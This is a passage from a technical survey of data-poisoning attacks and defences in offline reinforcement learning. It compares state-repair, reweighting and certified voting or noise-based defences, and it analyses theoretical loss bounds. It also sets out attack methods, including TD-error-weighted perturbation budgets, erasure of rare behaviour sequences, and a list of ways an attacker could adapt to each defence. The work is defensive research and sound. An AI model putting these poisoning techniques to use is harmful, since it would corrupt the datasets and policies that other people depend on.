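Repair raises every learner's overall average, and Decision Transformer gains the most. On the repaired data it beats its robust version, but almost all of that lead comes from the hammer task, where Robust Decision Transformer falls from 116.6 to 93.4 after repair while the plain version rises from 96.0 to 120.3. Without hammer, the two average 54.4 and 55.0. Poor repair probably didn't cause the robust version's fall, since the plain version improves on the same task. The fall could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals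 before and after repair overlap.

On average, IQL and Decision Transformer with ADG outperform the robust variants without repair. Liu and colleagues state that this holds in all scenarios, but on one Kitchen dataset, IQL scores 33.1 after repair and Robust IQL scores 35.4 without it.

Repair also removes most of the difference between the attack and random noise. Before repair, IQL scores 7.3 points higher under the attack than under noise. After repair, it averages 37.4 under noise and 37.9 under the attack. For each of the other learners, the two averages after repair differ by at most about two points. The simplest explanation is that ADG handles both kinds of false state about equally well, even though its theory covers only one of them.

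### Why not just delete the flagged states?

Liu and colleagues found that deleting suspect states, which is simpler than repairing them, didn't consistently help IQL or Robust IQL under random noise. Repair still gave better results when they also deleted the false states that the detector had missed, which is only possible with the original data. The sequence models did badly on episodes with gaps.

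With trajectory storage, a critic-based learner would lose about half its records to deletion when 30% of the states are false. This loss matters most for small datasets, where Liu and colleagues found the largest shortfall after deletion. On large datasets with tuple storage, deletion would remove only 30% of the records, and the owner could usually recover the original state from the neighbouring record instead.

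### Repair or lower weights?

UWMSG, TRACER and Robust Decision Transformer keep suspect records but give them less weight in some part of training. They don't need a separate cleaning stage, but each works only with its own training algorithm. ADG needs complete, ordered episodes, but its output works with any learner.

Some weighting methods also need data the owner knows is clean. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a small verified set of episodes from the main dataset. If the classifier gives an episode a probability d of belonging to the verified set, behaviour cloning weights it by d / (1 − d), kept between 0.001 and 2. The paper's state corruption adds Gaussian noise of 0.05 standard deviations, which is much milder than the Q-minimising attack.

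Weighting whole episodes would do little against an attack that alters states at random throughout the dataset. The average Hopper episode has 197 steps, so at a corruption rate of 0.3 practically every episode contains false states, leaving almost no clean ones to favour. *RoboDrop* (2026), which ranks robot episodes and removes the worst 10%, would face the same problem. It performs well when only some episodes are bad. On simulated robot-arm tasks with mistimed data, it raised the success rate from 84.0% to 91.6%, while removing episodes at random gave 83.4%.

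In the same experiments, two older methods perfectly separated episodes with false actions but did much worse on mistimed ones. Detection can therefore depend heavily on the type of corruption, and good results on corrupted actions are weak evidence that a detector will find Q-minimised states.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to samples whose recorded consequences are unusual for the action. An altered state could produce such a mismatch, but the experiments test noisy actions, shortened episodes and false labels instead. When all three were combined, the success rate on the robot-arm tasks fell by 12.9 percentage points with ordinary training and 6.8 with reweighting.

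The defences in Robust Decision Transformer add the least computing time. On Walker2d, Xu and colleagues trained the model in 1.28 hours, compared with 1.22 for the plain version and 4.14 for Robust IQL. TRACER roughly doubles Robust IQL's time per update. ADG took 0.78 hours on the same type of processor: 0.37 to train the detector, 0.22 to train the denoiser and 0.19 to restore the data.

Xu and Chen say ADG requires significant preprocessing and computation, while Liu and colleagues call the overhead minimal. Repair adds about 20% to IQL's training time but 64% to Decision Transformer's, so which description fits depends on the learner. The owner has to repair the data only once, however many learners later use it.

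### What a false alarm costs

If a true record looks false, lowering its weight loses information but adds nothing untrue, and the record can regain its influence as the network learns to predict it. The main danger is losing information about rare but useful behaviour. Repair permanently replaces the true state with an estimate, which adds a new error to the dataset.

If the restored states are accurate, repair can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose an attack moves a state by one standard deviation in some dimension, and restored values are typically off by 0.3 standard deviations. Restoring a false state reduces its squared error from 1 to 0.09, while restoring a true one raises it from 0 to 0.09. Repair then reduces the total error if there are at most ten false alarms for each correct detection. If the attacker moves states by only half a standard deviation, there must be fewer than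 two.

This calculation assumes that true and false states are equally easy to restore. But false alarms may cluster at abrupt but genuine events, such as a foot striking the ground, where the surrounding states predict the true state poorly. Liu and colleagues caution that ADG relies on consecutive states fitting together and may work less well in environments where movement is highly discontinuous.

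## How much worse could an attack be?

The Q-minimising state attack could be made much stronger. It picks records at random, applies the same limits to each and uses a critic that doesn't account for the learner's defences. Theory gives some idea of what a better attacker could achieve, and two attacks published in 2025 suggest that choosing the right records matters most.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

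Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who inspects the clean records and replaces a share c of them with anything at all. They assumed a linear problem, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. For episodes of H steps, they proved that no algorithm can reliably keep its loss below a constant times

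d · H · c

Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit, and it holds even if the attacker changes only rewards.

The proof relies on the attacker targeting whatever the data covers least. For example, a table of 100 state-action pairs is a linear problem with d = 100, and at least one pair must make up 1% of the data or less. An attacker who may alter 0.2% of all records can alter a fifth of the records for that pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can shift the pair's average reward by 0.2.

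Suppose the data shows an average reward of 0.6 for this action and 0.5 for an alternative. The data may be accurate, or the attacker may have raised the first average from 0.4. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, and whichever action it chooses, it loses 0.1 per step in one of them.

An attacker who changes only states could create similar confusion by taking records where the same action earned a high reward elsewhere and relabelling them with the target state. The Q-minimising attack can do this only between nearby states, and it chooses records at random, so it cannot concentrate on one state-action pair.

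Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in general once the number of features, d, reaches 1/c, where c is the fraction of data corrupted. At the usual corruption rate of 0.3, this limit is reached with four features. Robust IQL still keeps about 70% of its score at this rate, so either the benchmark attack is far from the worst case or the walking-robot tasks are easier than the worst linear problems.

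Zhang and colleagues also built a learner from robust regression that comes close to the limit. The learner's loss grows in proportion to c when the data covers all features well, although with a higher power of H. With poorer coverage, the loss grows with √c, which is 0.1 when c is 0.01. Ye and colleagues later achieved proportional growth under partial coverage, but only for false rewards and next states.

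With partial coverage, both methods need to know how much of the data is corrupted, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some such knowledge is necessary. Suppose 5% of records show action A, always with a reward of 1, and the rest show action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data is clean, A is better. But if an attacker could have altered 5% of the records, A's true reward may be 0. A learner that always does well on clean data must choose A, so if A's true reward is 0, it gets 0.5 less on average than it would from B. An online learner could check A's reward by trying it a few times.

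### When only a few features matter

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on d by assuming that only d₀ of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the data covers the best policy. The loss from corruption then grows with √(d₀ · c) instead of √(d · c). If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, that is a tenfold reduction. This does not contradict the earlier limit, because the worst cases in that proof need every feature to matter.

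The estimator behind this guarantee has to search through subsets of features, which takes too long on large problems. A faster estimator has a prediction error that grows with the fourth root of c, which is 0.32 instead of 0.1 when c is 0.01.

Tran and colleagues also count corrupted trajectories rather than individual records. An attacker who alters 30% of states at random would affect nearly every Hopper episode, so c, their fraction of corrupted trajectories, would be close to 1 and the guarantee would be useless.

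### What the guarantee for IQL covers

The theorem that Yang and colleagues prove is about ordinary IQL, not Robust IQL. It limits the difference between the return IQL would achieve after training on clean data and the return it achieves after training on poisoned data. Besides the usual imitation errors, the limit contains a corruption term:

2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(M · ζ / N)

N is the number of records. M is a limit on how much more often the policies that IQL imitates visit a state-action pair than the pair occurs in the data. The total corruption, ζ, is a sum over all records:

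ζ = Σ (2ζ_i + log ζ'_i)

The first part, ζ_i, measures how far false rewards and next states can shift a record's target. The term ζ'_i accounts for false states and actions. It is the largest ratio, in either direction, between any action's probability in state s_i under the original behaviour and its frequency in that state in the poisoned data.

If an action's share in some state rises from 1% to 30%, the ratio is 30 and its natural logarithm is 3.4. The logarithm keeps large ratios manageable, but the ratio is infinite if the attacker pairs an action with a state in which the original behaviour never used it. If the altered state never occurs in the clean data, the original probabilities aren't defined. The Q-minimising attack can easily produce such states, because its search has no rule that keeps them realistic.

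The definition fails even on clean data if taken literally. A log of continuous states almost never contains the same state twice, so the recorded action in each state has a frequency of 1 and every other action has a frequency of 0. The ratio is then infinite wherever the original policy could have taken a different action. The theorem makes sense for small tabular problems with plenty of data, or if frequencies are smoothed over similar states.

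The bound is also very loose when every ratio is finite. If rewards are not negative, no policy can lose more than R_max / (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the corruption term is informative only if √(M · ζ / N) is below 0.005. Even in the best case, where M = 1, if each altered record adds 3.4 to ζ, the term is informative only when at most two of Hopper's 402,000 records are altered.

Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust as long as ζ grows more slowly than N. In their experiments the corruption rate is fixed at 0.3, so ζ grows in proportion to N if each altered record contributes a similar amount. The corruption term then stays the same size however much data there is. They also argue that their result matches the √c loss of Zhang and colleagues, but this assumes that an altered record adds at most 1 to ζ on average, which needn't hold when an attacker can write anything into a record.

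### Spending more on records with large TD errors

Qiu and colleagues use a record's TD error to decide how much to change it. Their attacker has one budget for the whole dataset instead of a separate limit for each record. If m_i is the size of the change to record i and δ_i is its TD error, the attacker solves:

maximise Σ |δ_i| · m_i, subject to Σ m_i² ≤ B

The solution takes one step with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative of Σ |δ_i| · m_i − λ(Σ m_i² − B) to zero gives |δ_i| = 2λm_i, so each change should be proportional to the record's TD error. Using the whole budget then gives

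m_i = √B · |δ_i| / √(Σ δ_j²)

If four records have TD errors of 10, 1, 1 and 1 and the budget is 1, equal changes of 0.5 give a total of 6.5. The rule changes the first record by 0.985 and the others by about 0.099 each, for a total of 10.15. This advantage depends on a few extreme records. If TD errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the rule would beat equal changes by only 25%.

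After choosing the size of each change, the attacker moves the record in the direction that increases its TD error fastest. The rule for choosing the size doesn't account for how steep that increase is. To first order, the squared TD errors would rise most if each change were proportional to the TD error times the length of the gradient. The rule also sets no upper limit on any single change, so the most important records could look very strange.

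Qiu and colleagues compared four ways of altering Walker2d records. In the harshest setting, their attack reduced CQL's return from 3,718 to 681 and IQL's from 1,779 to 1,197. The table shows the average reduction in return across all seven settings.

| Learner | Random noise | Guided changes, random records | Guided changes, largest TD errors, equal limits | Guided changes, proportional to TD error |
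|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 8% | 21% | 50% | 62% |
| BCQ | 4% | 21% | 49% | 55% |
| BEAR | 4% | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| IQL | 1% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

For CQL, BCQ and BEAR, choosing the records with the largest TD errors more than doubles the damage. Making the changes proportional adds another 6 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that the Q-minimising attack could do much more damage if it didn't choose records at random, although Qiu and colleagues alter whole records and not just states.

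IQL is less affected, and in three of the seven settings, targeting the largest TD errors with equal limits did less damage to it than targeting random records. Its return without poisoning is also less than half of CQL's here, whereas the two score similarly on Walker2d in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Because the IQL agent was already doing poorly, its return had less room to fall.

### What the seven settings mean

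Qiu and colleagues label each setting with a pair of numbers, from (0.01, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.05), but don't define them in the text. Their product is always about 0.005, which suggests that the first is the share of records altered and the second is the size of the change.

The first number in each setting is more plausibly the share of records altered than the size of each change. On that reading, the attacker alters 1% of records by 0.5 in the first setting and 10% by 0.05 in the last. The sum of squared changes, which the method is supposed to keep within a budget, is then a tenth as large in the last setting as in the first, which would help explain why CQL's loss shrinks from 82% to 28% across the settings. If the first number were the size, the sum would grow tenfold while the damage shrank. The unit of the changes is unclear either way.

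The work also warrants caution because it is a technical report that attributes at least two well-known papers to the wrong authors, including the 2025 paper on certified defences discussed below. It contains no detection results, although according to its abstract the changes evade statistical and spectral detection. Its only table of scores is for Walker2d. In one CQL setting, equal limits reduced the return to 859 and proportional changes reduced it to 924, which contradicts the report's claim that proportional changes did the most damage in every configuration.

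### Erasing rare sequences

Zhou and colleagues target rare behaviour instead of large TD errors. If the log contains only a few examples of a robot recovering from a stumble, an attacker can remove most of what a learner could know about recovering by altering very little data. Their attack works as follows:

1. Group similar state-action pairs into clusters, eight of them for Walker2d, and label each step with its cluster.
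2. Divide the log into short sequences, usually of five steps, and merge repeated labels, so that A, A, B, B, C becomes the pattern A, B, C.
3. Count how often each pattern occurs and select the rarest ones, up to the poisoning rate.
4. Generate several slightly altered versions of each selected sequence, and keep the one whose new pattern is most common in the dataset.

In the main tests, the attacker altered the states and actions in 1% of the data by up to 5%, and the average return over four learners and four tasks fell by 83%. The average fell by 90% when the attacker clustered features from a trained agent's network instead of the raw data. CQL's return on Walker2d dropped from 3,132 to 438 with the raw data and to 263 with the network's features. An attacker who could see and edit only 1% of the dataset still reduced CQL's Walker2d return to 952.

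Under the 5% limit, the attacker can change every entry in a state by up to 5% of the largest entry, so smaller entries can change by more than 5% of their own values. If a Hopper's largest entry is a velocity of 4, the attacker can change its angles by up to 0.2 radians, which is the tilt that ends an episode.

Zhou and colleagues found that turning rare patterns into common ones did more damage than deleting the rare patterns or targeting sequences with notable Q-values. They suggest that high-value behaviour is often common in the data, so the learner has many other examples of it.

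The results for behaviour cloning are hard to reconcile with other tests. On Hopper, its return fell by 89%, from 3,450 to 384, although 99% of the data was unchanged. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, it lost about 4% on average when the attacker altered 30% of the states by up to one standard deviation. Rare recoveries could explain part of this difference, but the 89% loss needs independent confirmation. It is also uncertain whether the tests used an ordinary clean simulator, because Zhou and colleagues define the damage using the poisoned agent's return in a "trigger environment". That term comes from backdoor attacks, which plant a signal that sets off bad behaviour at test time, and this attack has no such signal.

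They also tried to find the poisoned data with GradCon, an anomaly detector. When 5% of the data was poisoned, GradCon caught about a quarter of the poisoned points. Only 8% of the points it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected from flagging points at random. They didn't test a detector built for trajectories, such as the one in ADG.

### No one has tested an attack adapted to the defence

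All the defences discussed so far were tested against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. Only the defences were ever adapted, as when Yang and colleagues tuned Robust IQL to each attack. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a motivated attacker can get around defences that have no guarantee.

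An attacker who knew the defence could exploit how it works:

- To get past Robust IQL's penalty for disagreement among critics, the attacker could search for states that every critic in an ensemble rates as equally bad for the recorded action.
- Against the Huber loss, the attacker could create many moderate errors instead of a few large ones, preferably in places with no clean records nearby.
- Against Robust Decision Transformer's weighting, the attacker could look for states that produce a prediction error of about 0.71, where a record has the most influence under the MuJoCo setting.
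- Against ADG, the attacker could train the same detector and discard any change it flags, or shift several consecutive states smoothly together.

These attacks might fail. For example, the defender's critics could disagree about a state even if the attacker's critics agreed. But until someone tests them, the published scores measure only how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

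In a simpler adaptive attack, the attacker could use the existing method to prepare several poisoned files, train the defence on each and release the one that does the most damage. Training Robust IQL four times on each of ten files would take about 13 days on one machine, at the speed measured on Hopper. The attacker would also need a simulator to score the results, and D4RL provides one.

### Certified defences: training many policies and voting

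A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount. The proof covers attackers who know the defence, whether they alter states, actions or rewards.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the first such framework for offline reinforcement learning. It divides the trajectories into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a group based only on that trajectory's contents, so altering one trajectory never moves another to a different group.

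Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change and affects only one policy. Each affected policy can switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. K changes therefore can't alter the decision if the margin is larger than 2K. Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15. The margin is 20, so the action is safe against up to nine changes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the action is safe against up to four replacements.

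COPA gives two kinds of guarantee. The first is that the action in a particular state stays the same, which matters most in critical moments, such as when a car must brake for a pedestrian. COPA can strengthen this guarantee by adding up votes from several recent states, since good actions often stay the same from one moment to the next. The second is a minimum total reward for an episode, which COPA finds by searching every course the episode could take if the attacker changed the vulnerable votes.

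The search works only with a limited set of actions and an environment without randomness. It also grows exponentially with episode length, so Liu, Cullen and colleagues limited it to 400 steps in the Atari game Freeway, where episodes normally last 2,000, and to 75 steps in Breakout, where they normally last 600.

COPA couldn't certify anything against the Q-minimising attack at c = 0.3, even if Hopper's torques were limited to a few discrete values. The attack alters nearly all of the 2,041 Hopper episodes, which counts as about 4,000 changes. To certify even a unanimous vote against that many changes, COPA would need more than 8,000 policies, each trained on separate episodes.

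### Certified defences: adding noise to training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. It adds random noise to each training update, which limits how much any small set of records, including poisoned ones, can affect the outcome.

If training has this property for up to r changed records, their basic guarantee is

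J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−k) · (J(clean) − b · q)

J is the average return, b is the largest possible return, and k and q describe the strength of the privacy guarantee. With k = 0.69 and a negligible q, the poisoned policy keeps at least half of the clean return. If the guarantee has to cover more changed records, k rises and the guaranteed return falls. Unlike COPA's reward guarantee, this one also covers continuous actions and environments with randomness. But it applies to the average over many randomly trained policies, so an individual policy could do worse.

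Calculating the guarantee also requires an estimate of the clean return. Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained 50 policies for each game and played ten episodes with each policy. Needing such trial runs would be a serious obstacle in medicine.

The method's tests used datasets of two million records. The next table gives results for DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, at the noise levels where its clean return is closest to COPA's. The last two columns show the average number of changes a decision can withstand.

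| Game | Method | Clean return | Altered records | Altered trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noisy training | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noisy training | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

On Freeway, noisy training withstands almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA, but on Breakout it withstands only slightly more. Adding noise raises the guaranteed number of tolerated trajectories but lowers the clean return. On Breakout, the highest noise level raises that number to 16.9 and lowers the return to 268.4.

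Liu, Cullen and colleagues report a much larger advantage over COPA for the total return on Freeway, but the two percentages can't be compared directly. Their method guarantees a loss of less than half the return with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 7.17% is 70 of their 976 trajectories, but 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory, so COPA's figure must refer to a larger dataset.

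The guarantees cover a far smaller percentage of the data when an attacker alters individual records instead of whole trajectories. Liu, Cullen and colleagues found that the guarantee on total return covers about ten times as many altered records as altered trajectories. On Freeway, this would be roughly 700 of the two million records, or 0.035%, whereas the Q-minimising attack alters 30%.

They tested only one robot, HalfCheetah, with IQL as the learner. The noise reduced its clean score from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise level. They certified only the total return for HalfCheetah, because their guarantee for individual actions requires a finite set of actions.

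Both defences count how many records or trajectories an attacker changes, but not how far each one moves, so a state shifted by one standard deviation counts the same as a completely invented record. A guarantee that accounted for the size of each shift might cover more of the changes that the Q-minimising attack makes.
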